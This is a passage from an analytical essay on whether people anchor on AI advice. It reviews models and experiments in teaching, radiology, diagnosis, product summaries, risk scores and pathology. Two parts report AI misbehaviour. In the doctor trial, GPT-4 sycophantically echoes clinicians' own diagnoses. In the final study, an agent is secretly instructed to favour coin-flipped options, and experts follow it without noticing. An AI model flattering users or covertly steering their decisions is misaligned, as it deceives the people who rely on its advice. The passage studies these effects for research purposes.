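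Suppose an AI predicts that a student will fail a course. The teacher starts with even odds, and the student's record makes passing twice as likely as failing, so the teacher's own evidence for failing has a strength of 1/2. The AI is right 60 percent of the time, so its prediction has a strength of 60/40, or 1.5.

With beta = 1: 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the teacher rejects the AI's answer.

With beta = 2: 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125, so the teacher follows it.

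The decision changes at a beta of about 1.7. A teacher with a beta of 1.5 gives the AI too much weight but still predicts a pass, so a record of final decisions would show no effect.

The larger problem is that a teacher can follow the AI without having a high beta. A teacher with a beta of 1 who believes that the AI is right 69 percent of the time gets the same odds, 1.125. One who knows the true accuracy but reads the student's record less attentively after seeing the AI's answer can get nearly the same odds. Rastogi and colleagues use alpha to represent selective accessibility, and an alpha of 0.5 reduces the record's influence enough to make the odds about 1.06. The teacher would therefore make the same prediction after overweighting the AI, overestimating its accuracy or misreading the record.

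### When stopping early is rational

The Bayesian benchmark treats thinking as free. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, assume instead that it takes valuable time. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a random change to the current estimate. The person always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, so the estimate can drift back toward the anchor. After enough steps the anchor has no influence. But each step removes about the same fraction of the remaining bias, so the benefit of another step keeps shrinking while its cost stays the same. On average:

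estimate ≈ anchor × r^t + considered view × (1 − r^t)

Here t is the number of steps and r is the share of the bias that remains after each step. Suppose the pathologist starts from 70, would settle on 40 after unlimited thought, and removes 30 percent of the remaining distance with each step. This example ignores any evidence in the AI's figure. The estimate goes from 70 to 61, 54.7, 50.3, 47.2 and 45. If another step is worth the time only when it improves the estimate by at least 4 points, the pathologist should stop after three steps, at about 50. If errors matter twice as much, a gain of 2 points is enough, and the pathologist should stop after five steps, at 45. Stopping is rational in both cases, although both estimates are still biased toward the AI's figure.

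The model predicts that people anchor less when errors are penalized and more when time is penalized. The same team tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), where online participants predicted when a bus would leave. They saw the timetable and ten earlier departure times, and in some rounds they lost points for each second they took, for each unit of error, or for both. In one experiment, which had 43 participants after exclusions, people first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time. Their estimates moved 44 percent of the way from that anchor to the actual departure time when only errors were penalized, and 24.5 percent when only time was. The pattern was similar in an experiment where the researchers gave the 24 participants no anchor.

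Actual departure times were partly random, so nobody could have adjusted all the way from the anchor to the correct answer, and only the differences between the rounds are informative. Someone in a hurry may also have just given a typical departure time, which would look like a small adjustment from the anchor. The larger experiments by Röseler and colleagues imposed time limits and found no increase in anchoring. Lieder and colleagues instead let people choose how long to think, which may matter, but if every step of adjustment takes time, a short deadline should also increase anchoring. The theory shows that bias can be rational, but the evidence that people are rational in this way is mixed.

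It also leaves open whether the anchor was a sensible place to start. Lieder and colleagues argue that a number somebody mentions in everyday life is usually relevant, and an AI's figure normally is too. A harder problem for AI tools is that extra time and errors may affect different people. Spending longer on each slide delays a pathologist with a long queue, while an error harms the patient, so stopping early could be rational for the pathologist and still be bad policy for the hospital.

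### The student-prediction experiments

Rastogi and colleagues started from the resource-rational account and tested whether extra time would help people reject an AI's mistakes. In their first experiment, 47 online workers in the United States predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten characteristics such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 cases, seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The AI's accuracy matched the stated 85 percent on the practice cases but was only 66.5 percent on new students.

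The test had 36 cases, and this time the AI's prediction was visible from the start. The researchers reversed its predictions on 8 cases that it had originally got right. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. On the reversed cases, they disagreed with the AI 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 percent with 25. Each extra second added about 1 percentage point to disagreement (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). On the other cases, disagreement stayed near 10 percent.

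This experiment had no group without the AI, so it can't show whether extra time weakened the influence of the AI's prediction or just let people study the student's record properly, as it would have without the AI. Collins adds that disagreement with the AI doesn't show whether people are adjusting away from an anchor or accepting the AI's answer unless they see a clear reason not to.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, added a group without the AI. The AI now used only seven of the ten characteristics, so participants had some information that it lacked. It was right about 60 percent of the time, although the training again suggested 85 percent. Among the four groups with the AI, one had a constant time per case and another had either 10 or 25 seconds at random. The other two had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of these groups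 also saw whether it was low or high.

Overall accuracy hardly differed. People working alone were right 61.9 percent of the time, and the groups with the AI were right 61.0 to 61.9 percent of the time. The differences were large when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In those cases, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 to 37.5 percent in three of the groups with the AI and 43.8 percent in the group that also saw its confidence level. Time does not explain the gap, because one of the three less accurate groups had the same 25 seconds for these cases as the people working alone. Participants were assigned at random, so the AI's predictions must have changed their decisions.

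### Were the participants biased?

The model makes it easy to check Collins's objection that participants had good reason to trust the AI. If the teacher in the earlier example believes that the AI is 85 percent accurate, the strength of its evidence is 85/15, or about 5.7. The odds that the AI's answer is correct are then 0.5 × 5.7, or about 2.8, so an unbiased teacher should follow it. A researcher who put the true accuracy of 60 percent into the model would need a beta of about 4.3 to explain the same odds, and would conclude that a rational teacher was extremely anchored.

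Participants may even have trusted the AI less than its stated accuracy justified. People working alone were right about 62 percent of the time, so their odds of being right on a typical case were roughly 1.6 to 1. Someone who believed the AI was 85 percent accurate should have overruled it only when the student's record was unusually clear. Yet participants overruled between 36 and 44 percent of its wrong, low-confidence predictions.

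The participants could have lowered their opinion of the AI during the test. Collins compares them to a parent whose child says a coin is normal and then tosses two heads, which gives the parent little reason to doubt the coin. But forty cases provide more evidence than two tosses, so a rational participant may have trusted the AI less by the end. Rastogi and colleagues also defend the gap between stated and actual accuracy as realistic, because an AI often performs worse on cases unlike those in its training data. That danger is real, but it is a case of misplaced trust, which an honest accuracy figure might correct without changing when people see the AI's answer.

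Collins's model treats the AI's prediction and the student's record as independent evidence, but the AI used only characteristics that the participants could also see. Someone who could interpret those characteristics perfectly would have learned nothing from the AI's prediction, however accurate it was. The participants had practised on 15 cases and could not interpret them perfectly, so the rational weight for the prediction was somewhere between zero and the full weight for an 85 percent accurate source. Collins's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the experiments demonstrate bias, but it doesn't show that the participants weighed the AI's predictions correctly. Repeating the second experiment while showing participants the AI's true accuracy would be much more informative.

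### Whether people use AI advice too much or too little

Collins goes further and argues that people more often depart too far from good AI advice. The student-prediction task shows how the same behaviour can look like either too much reliance or too little. Suppose someone follows 83 percent of the AI's right answers and overrules 30 percent of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, this person is right 61.8 percent of the time, about the same as the participants. If the AI really were right 85 percent of the time, the same person would be right 75 percent of the time and would do ten points better by always following it.

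Collins illustrated such overadjustment by reanalysing data that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2018. Among people who chose to use a forecasting model, those who could adjust its forecasts by a limited amount did about as well as the model alone. Those who could change a limited number of forecasts as they wished made larger errors than the model alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better alone, but outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision.

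*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, the people or the AI. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, and results vary a great deal between tasks.

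These averages fit Collins's view, since people who depart from a better AI usually lose accuracy, but they do not prove it, because people can also lose accuracy by misjudging when to follow the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. People would have reached 69 percent if they never overruled a wrong answer and rejected about 5 percent of the right ones, or if they overruled half the wrong answers and rejected 24 percent of the right ones. A rational person with the AI's advice should do at least as well as the person or the AI alone, so the average loss shows that people combine the information badly, but not whether they follow the AI too much or too little.

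Studies that estimate the weights directly give Collins more support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving an AI too little weight can't by itself make its advice harmful. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its probabilities as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

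Kong and colleagues reached a similar result with 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions using one of two older language models. Access to a model raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave its information only about 0.29 of the rational weight. Giving its information the full rational weight would have raised accuracy by another 2.6 points for the stronger model, GPT-4o, and by almost nothing for the weaker one. Kong and colleagues also warn against always raising trust to that level, because people who overlook the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's count the shared evidence twice, and trusting the AI too little partly compensates for this.

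Collins is probably right that underuse is common when the AI is more accurate than its user, but people who underuse the AI can still be anchored by it. Suppose a pathologist's own reading is 40 and the AI's figure is 70, with typical errors of 10 points for the pathologist and 5 for the AI. The rational weight on the AI's figure is 0.8, which gives an answer of 64. Seeing the figure pulls the pathologist's reading from 40 to 46 without their noticing, and they then deliberately move a quarter of the remaining distance, to 52. The total weight on the AI's figure is 0.4, half the rational weight, and the anchor accounts for 6 of the 12 points moved. Without the anchor, the pathologist would end at 47.5, even further from the best answer. A study that measures only the total weight would detect the underuse but not the anchoring.

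### Tests that can separate the two

One way to separate anchoring from reasoned reliance is to vary the AI's reliability and tell people accurately how reliable it is. When the AI's typical error doubles from 10 to 20, the weight a rational pathologist gives its answer falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If anchoring also pulls their reading a third of the way, the effective weight falls from 0.67 to 0.47 and will not go below 0.33 however bad the AI becomes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the weight on an AI's advice rose with people's belief in its accuracy and fell with their confidence in their own view. This is good evidence that people reason about reliability, but the formula predicts the same pattern for someone who is also anchored. Researchers therefore need to measure the weight that remains when the AI is very unreliable. They should also ask participants how accurate they think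 the AI is, because people may not believe the stated figure.

Advice that contains no information should get no weight, so any shift toward it directly measures anchoring. Hütter and Fiedler found such shifts, as did Schultze and colleagues. The test's weakness is that participants may suspect the advice is better than the researchers admit. Generating the number in front of them, as Englich and colleagues did with dice, makes that suspicion less likely.

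Bayes' rule also shows why changing the order of the information is a useful test. Multiplying 0.5 by 1.5 gives the same result as multiplying 1.5 by 0.5, so seeing the AI's answer before or after the other evidence should not change a person's final judgment.

If useless advice or the order in which people see information changes their judgments, that counts against the Bayesian benchmark. The resource-rational account predicts both effects, because a person who stops thinking early stays near the starting point. Researchers could test this account by repeating either experiment with higher stakes for errors. Weaker anchoring would fit the idea that people sensibly trade off time against error, whereas saving time would be a poor explanation if anchoring stayed the same size.

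The remaining test is whether the AI's answer changes how people read the other evidence. With the AI's overall answer on the screen, researchers could ask teachers how strongly a student's absences point to failure, or ask pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in one marked region. A changed reading may be an improvement, because the AI may have drawn attention to something the person would have missed. Randomly assigning people to see different AI answers can help show whether the reading is distorted. If pathologists who see an overall figure of 70 report a higher share of tumour cells in the marked region than those who see 30, at least one group has misread the same tissue. They would have made that error before deciding how much to trust the AI, so telling them its true accuracy would not correct it.

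## Experiments that change when people see the AI's answer

A consistent reasoner should reach the same conclusion whether the AI's answer comes before or after the other evidence. Comparing people who see the AI's answer first with people who first judge the case themselves therefore tests whether the order affects their conclusions.

A difference between the groups shows that at least one order biases people, but not which one, because human-first users also have an anchor, their own first answer. The pathologist in the earlier example would say 40 percent alone, and the equally accurate AI says 70. The best combined answer is 55, but an AI-first pathologist who counts the AI's figure twice ends at 60. A human-first pathologist who writes down 40 and then moves 39 percent of the way to the AI's figure (the average for advice in general) ends at about 52. Of the 8 points between 60 and 52,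 about 5 come from anchoring on the AI and 3 from attachment to the 40, but a researcher who had only the two final answers could not calculate this split.

Measuring accuracy is of limited help, because a workflow that pulls people toward the AI's answer will score well in any experiment where the AI is more accurate than they are, and badly where it is less accurate.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

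Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60 percent or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

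Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings in the AI-first group and 89 percent in the human-first group. The AI flagged only 11 percent of findings, so most of this agreement was that a finding was absent. The gap was larger among the findings the AI flagged, of which AI-first radiologists marked 71 percent as present and human-first radiologists marked 65 percent. With so few participants, that difference could still be due to chance.

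Findings close to the 60 percent line provide better evidence. Both groups could read the AI's exact confidence, and a finding at 61 percent is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59. Yet AI-first radiologists marked 20 percent of the findings just below the line and 48 percent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the human-first group, the jump was from 25 to 40 percent, or 15 points. Both groups judged the same X-rays, so differences between the X-rays can't explain why one jump was larger. The extra 13 points are also hard to justify as sensible use of the AI's information, because the triangle added almost nothing to the confidence figure beside it. The triangle may have drawn the radiologists' attention to findings they would otherwise have passed over.

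The effect was mostly limited to non-urgent findings. AI-first radiologists marked 76 percent of the flagged non-urgent findings, compared with 65 percent in the human-first group, but the two groups marked urgent ones at nearly the same rate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only weak evidence that people check the AI more carefully when a mistake would matter.

The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and kept their own in about 95 percent of the cases where the two conflicted. The AI was right on 94 percent of findings and the radiologists on 90 percent, so they would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more often. Their reluctance is consistent with anchoring on their own answers. Effort may also explain some of it, since Fogliato and colleagues point out that changing an answer means reopening a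 finished analysis.

The revisions can also be used to estimate what the radiologists would have done without the AI. In 47 cases, a human-first radiologist added a finding after seeing that the AI had flagged it. These additions account for about 4 percentage points of the group's 65 percent rate, so their unaided rate was about 61 percent. On this estimate, seeing the AI's answer first raised the rate by about 10 points, and seeing it second raised it by about 4. The 10-point figure assumes that the two small groups would have performed alike without the AI.

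Earlier experiments with lay participants gave mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, when people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, one experiment found slightly better predictions, one found less reliance on wrong advice, and one found no difference in anchoring or accuracy.

### AI as a first or second opinion

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial with a language model, which involved 70 doctors in the United States. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group could use the system from the start. The 43 in the human-first group answered with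 ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system and revised them. Two graders scored each case without knowing which group it came from.

The AI-first doctors scored 85 percent on average, and the human-first doctors scored 82 percent. The AI alone scored 87 percent. The human-first doctors had averaged 75 percent on their first answers, when they used only ordinary resources, so their rise to 82 percent includes anything they gained from taking a second look.

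The 3-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), adds that the trial could reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more and describes its results as hypothesis-generating. The trial is good evidence against a large advantage for human-first in this setting, but AI-first could still have a considerable advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percent better, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. The groups did equally well at listing evidence.

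The doctors were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. After the second opinion, the human-first doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of these doctors never discussed a case with the system beyond the required input, yet all fourteen changed something. One likely reason is that the system compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticised both. AI-first doctors could request this comparison but did not receive it automatically, so the groups differed in more than when they saw the AI's answer.

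The two groups also received different advice. In the human-first group, the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case. The researchers had told it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but their transcripts suggested it had not. They checked 29 cases from each group. In the human-first sample, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. In the AI-first sample, the AI had seen no doctor's answers, and its list included all three of a human-first doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3 percent of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

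Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the doctor. They connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may result from training on human ratings that reward agreement. A doctor who finds all three of their diagnoses on the AI's list appears to have independent confirmation, but some of the agreement comes from the AI repeating the doctor's own answers. This also makes the AI less likely to correct a wrong first answer, and so much less useful as a second opinion.

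The researchers had not planned this check, the sample was small, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The doctors' scores still rose, so the advice was of some use despite the echo. But the echo undermines the trial as a test of anchoring, because the two groups differed in what information they had as well as when they saw it. The radiologists' AI could not have this problem because it worked from the X-ray alone, whereas a chatbot can pick up the user's opinion from anything they type. A cleaner experiment would generate the AI's answer from the case alone and hide it until the doctor had committed to a view.

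*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much doctors change their answers after committing to them. Twenty clinicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, then revised their lists using either internet search or AMIE, a Google language model built for diagnosis. With AMIE, the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis rose from 36.1 to 51.7 percent, but AMIE alone reached 59.1 percent. Clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis from their list in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search, so the losses with AMIE aren't clear evidence of harm from wrong AI advice. No group saw AMIE's list first, so the experiment can't show whether making their own lists first limited how much the clinicians improved.

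### Why human-first sometimes does better

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found a clear advantage in showing physicians the AI's advice after they had made an initial diagnosis (human-first). The physicians said their thoughts aloud as they worked. Human-first physicians performed better than those who saw the advice alongside the clinical information, and those who had no AI performed worst. The human-first group also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

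The AI-first physicians had the same advice as the human-first group but used it less well. Anchoring on one's own answer can't explain this result, because it would have made the human-first group worse. The AI-first physicians may have anchored on the AI's answer, or put in less effort once an answer was available, which could have the same effect. Thinking aloud may also have contributed to the difference, since someone who has to explain why they disagree with the AI will probably take the disagreement more seriously than a radiologist clicking through 33 findings in silence. The human-first advantage reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* may therefore be smaller in a busy clinic.

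In one experiment, 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video in two workflows, one where they recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and one where they saw it at once. The better order depended on the case. *The Devil's Advocate* reports that forming a view first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones, while seeing the AI's answer at once risked automation bias on simpler ones. The paper attributes the problem with difficult cases to professional identity, because an AI that contradicts a recorded diagnosis seems to challenge the expert's authority. Ordinary anchoring on one's own answer could produce much the same pattern, because first answers are wrong more often on difficult cases and sticking to them therefore leads to more errors. The identity account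 would be more convincing if the resistance were weaker when nobody else could see the first diagnosis.

Groups show a similar trade-off. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with help from an algorithm. Teams adopted early advice more readily and made better decisions with it, but they put less effort into reasoning together about how the parts of the problem were related. When the algorithm was poor, heavier reliance and less shared reasoning together made early advice harmful. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams designing a new product also made better decisions when a chatbot helped them in the first half of the task instead of the second. But this chatbot supplied facts the team needed, not a recommendation, and any team would do better with more time to use those facts.

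The veterinary radiologists show why the quality of the AI matters so much. On findings that experts seldom dispute, AI-first radiologists were right 96 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94 percent for the human-first group. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent. The AI-first workflow therefore gained 2 points on the AI's right answers and lost 4 on its wrong ones:

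overall gain from AI-first = 2 × (share of AI answers that are right) − 4 × (share that are wrong)

The AI-first workflow comes out 1.7 points ahead if the AI is right 95 percent of the time and 1 point behind if it is right half the time. The two workflows are level when the AI is right two thirds of the time. The underlying gaps are within the margin of error, so these figures only illustrate how the better workflow depends on the AI's accuracy.

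If a trial finds that people are more accurate when they see the AI's answer before making their own judgment, that doesn't show they use the AI sensibly. As AI systems improve, showing the answer first should improve accuracy in more trials even if people accept it without thinking, because too few answers will be wrong to affect the average. Researchers studying anchoring should report results separately for right and wrong AI answers and include enough wrong ones to measure the difference.

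### Where an AI summary appears

Many people now see AI summaries at the top of web pages, which puts them in an AI-first workflow without their having to choose it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that Amazon generates from customer reviews. For each of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, 278 people in the United States read the seller's description and rated the product on a five-point scale. They then read an AI summary and four customer reviews, in random order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers rewrote real summaries to create favourable and unfavourable versions that covered the same features, and paired them with favourable or unfavourable reviews.

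In the researchers' statistical model, a summary moved people's attitude toward its verdict by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. Unfavourable summaries had much more influence than favourable ones. When summaries came first, unfavourable ones lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while favourable ones raised them by about 0.3. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and people sided with the reviews when the two sources conflicted. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgment and that only reviews can displace the anchor.

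That conclusion goes further than the measurements, which record how much a rating changed immediately after each source appeared. Imagine a shopper who gives a camera 3.5 after the description and 4 after reading both a bad summary and good reviews, whatever the order. The bad summary alone would take the rating to 2, and the good reviews alone would take it to 4.5. When the summary comes first, it moves the rating by 1.5 points, and the reviews then raise it to 4. When the summary comes second, it moves the rating by only 0.5 points, from 4.5 to 4. The summary appears three times as powerful in first place, although the order has no effect on the shopper's final rating. (The reviews would move this shopper more in second place, but they would have less to add there when they agreed with the summary, so their average influence could still be similar in both positions.)

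Wang and colleagues' preregistered test used the immediate changes in ratings, so it does not settle whether an early summary still influences people after they have read the reviews. A direct test would compare the final ratings of people who saw the same summary and reviews in opposite orders. But for shoppers who read only the summary, the immediate change is the whole effect, and that change was clearly large when the summary was unfavourable.

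Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in about 16 percent of cases, although the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate the summary's influence. That may be true, but a participant could correctly judge the reviews more helpful even if the summary had moved their rating more. Asking participants which source had changed their mind would have been a better test.

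An experiment planned in *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026), which has no results yet, could help separate the effect of order from the effect of trust. In a forecasting task modelled on aviation, some participants would see the AI's advice first and others would make their own forecast first. Half of each group would also receive warnings about the AI's accuracy. If an early answer affects how people read the evidence before they decide how far to trust the AI, a warning should reduce the answer's influence less in the AI-first group. If the warning works equally well in both groups, trust is probably the more important factor.

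### Judgments with and without the AI

Other experiments compare judgments made with and without an AI's answer. Measuring only accuracy can hide an anchor's influence, as an older pair of experiments on criminal risk scores shows. In the first, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles. A second also saw each defendant's score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used by many American courts, and a third saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias. Participants were right 54.2 percent of the time with the profiles alone, 51.0 percent with the score, and 53.5 percent with the score and warning, and the differences were not statistically significant. COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time.

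Changing the scores shifted people's risk ratings in the second experiment, although the scores had seemed to make no difference on the earlier evidence. The researchers lowered every score by up to 3 points for one group and raised it by up to 3 points for another, on a scale that went up to 10. The first group gave the defendants an average risk rating of 3.88, and the second group gave the same defendants 5.96. The anchoring index, averaged over the defendants, was 0.57, higher than in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

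The two results are compatible because the first experiment measured the accuracy of people's predictions, while the second measured how much the scores shifted their ratings. People who see a score can change some right predictions to wrong ones and some wrong ones to right ones without changing their overall accuracy much. A person can also raise a defendant's rating from 3 to 4 and still predict no further crime. Neither experiment shows that participants relied on the scores too much. They had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the scores, and a score from a program used in court seems worth taking into account.

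Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts judge 20 images without the AI and again with it two weeks later, and measured both the experts' accuracy and how much their judgments changed. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

The experts' average weight of advice, on the bounded version of the measure, was 0.51. The regression gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's figure and 0.55 to the expert's earlier estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but they acknowledge that a rational person would also give a weight of about 0.5 to independent advice from an equally accurate source. The experts had no feedback that would have justified trusting the AI much more or much less than themselves, so it was reasonable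 to give the two estimates about equal weight. Doing so would be expected to reduce their errors, and their errors did fall. Some of the movement may also have come from the second look rather than from the AI, so the average weight is weak evidence of bias.

Results near the 25 percent cutoff for DNA sequencing are less reassuring. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched from the opposite side of the cutoff to the AI's side. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, even though the AI improved the average estimate. These 38 errors make up about 7 percent of all estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other medical fields have found rates of 6 to 11 percent. The AI may not have caused all 38, however, because an expert whose first estimate was 23 percent could easily give 27 percent two weeks later without any AI.

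The experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers interpret the 0.30 as a failure to disregard bad advice. But the experts could not know for certain which advice was bad, and even a source somewhat less accurate than its user deserves some weight. The experts may also have been worse at telling good advice from bad than the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 suggests. An expert whose first estimate was far from the truth would often have moved closer to it on a second look, even without the AI, and the AI's figure was in that direction whenever its advice was better.

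Time pressure increased the pull of the AI. With the countdown, the weight on its figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 in the regression and from 0.48 to 0.54 on the bounded measure. Röseler and colleagues found no such increase in their laboratory experiments. The difference may be that an AI's figure is useful evidence, and useful evidence deserves more weight when a person's own judgment gets worse. The experts' unaided errors grew from 13.6 to 15.3 points under the countdown. For an AI with an average error of 14 points, the formula for unrelated errors gives:

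without the countdown: 13.6² / (13.6² + 14²) ≈ 0.49

with the countdown: 15.3² / (15.3² + 14²) ≈ 0.54

The 14-point figure is an assumption, but it shows that an increase of this size could be entirely rational. Experts may have relied on the AI because they were rushed and knew their own estimates were less reliable.

People wrongly switched across the 25 percent line 19 times both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

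Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimate of an image moved slightly less toward the AI's figure. Those who were more confident after seeing the figure had moved further toward it, by about 0.08 on the bounded measure for each step on a five-point confidence scale. They reported this later confidence when they submitted their estimates, so confidence could have increased their reliance on the AI, or ending up close to the AI's figure could equally have made them more confident.

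More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The weight they gave its answer fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), so the most experienced would give it about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced. In Englich's studies of sentencing, by contrast, experience did not protect judges from the influence of irrelevant numbers. But an AI's figure is relevant, and more accurate pathologists should give it less weight. If the experienced experts were no more accurate than their colleagues, they were passing up useful advice. The experiment provides little evidence about beginners, since only 2 of the 28 experts had less than five years of experience.

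## Experiments that randomise what the AI recommends

A pathologist and an AI system that examine the same tissue will often agree even if neither influences the other. Researchers can remove this source of agreement by choosing the AI's recommendation at random. A random recommendation contains no information about the case, so people who ignore it will match it only as often as chance predicts.

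With two options and a fair coin, that is half the time, whatever people prefer. Suppose 70 percent of analysts working alone would measure a farm's productivity by its crop yield per hectare, and 30 percent by its yield relative to costs. An AI recommends one of these measures at random, and the analysts ignore it. Then 70 percent will match the AI when it recommends yield per hectare and 30 percent when it recommends the other measure, for an average of 50 percent. Apart from sampling error, the AI must have caused any matching above that level:

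match rate = 50% + ½ × (share choosing A when the AI recommends A − share choosing A when the AI recommends B)

The gap in brackets is the effect of the recommendation. If nobody chooses an option just to defy the AI, the gap is also the share of choices that would have been different if the random assignment had gone the other way.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

On 27 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment of this kind with professional analysts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents it as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give the full account in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* They recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences, and had them analyse data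 with an AI coding agent.

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary, subsidised advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or discontinuing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent. The German AI news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and that the task took about an hour.

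Each analyst had to make four decisions about method and then the recommendation. For each of the five, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options that analyst's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the match rate for each decision about method:

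| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusting for differences in levels, or comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only farms enrolled in the service | 81% |

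The average was 86 percent, which gives a gap of 72 points by the formula above. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same estimate (p < 0.001). At least 72 percent of the choices would therefore have gone the other way if the coin had landed the other way. If nobody defied the agent, the other 28 percent would have been the same regardless, and about half of those happened to match what the agent favoured.

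The differences between the decisions are less certain. People who knew statistics but not farming may have had firmer views on how to compare groups than on how to measure a farm's productivity. But with 50 analysts, the difference between 92 and 81 percent could be due to chance.

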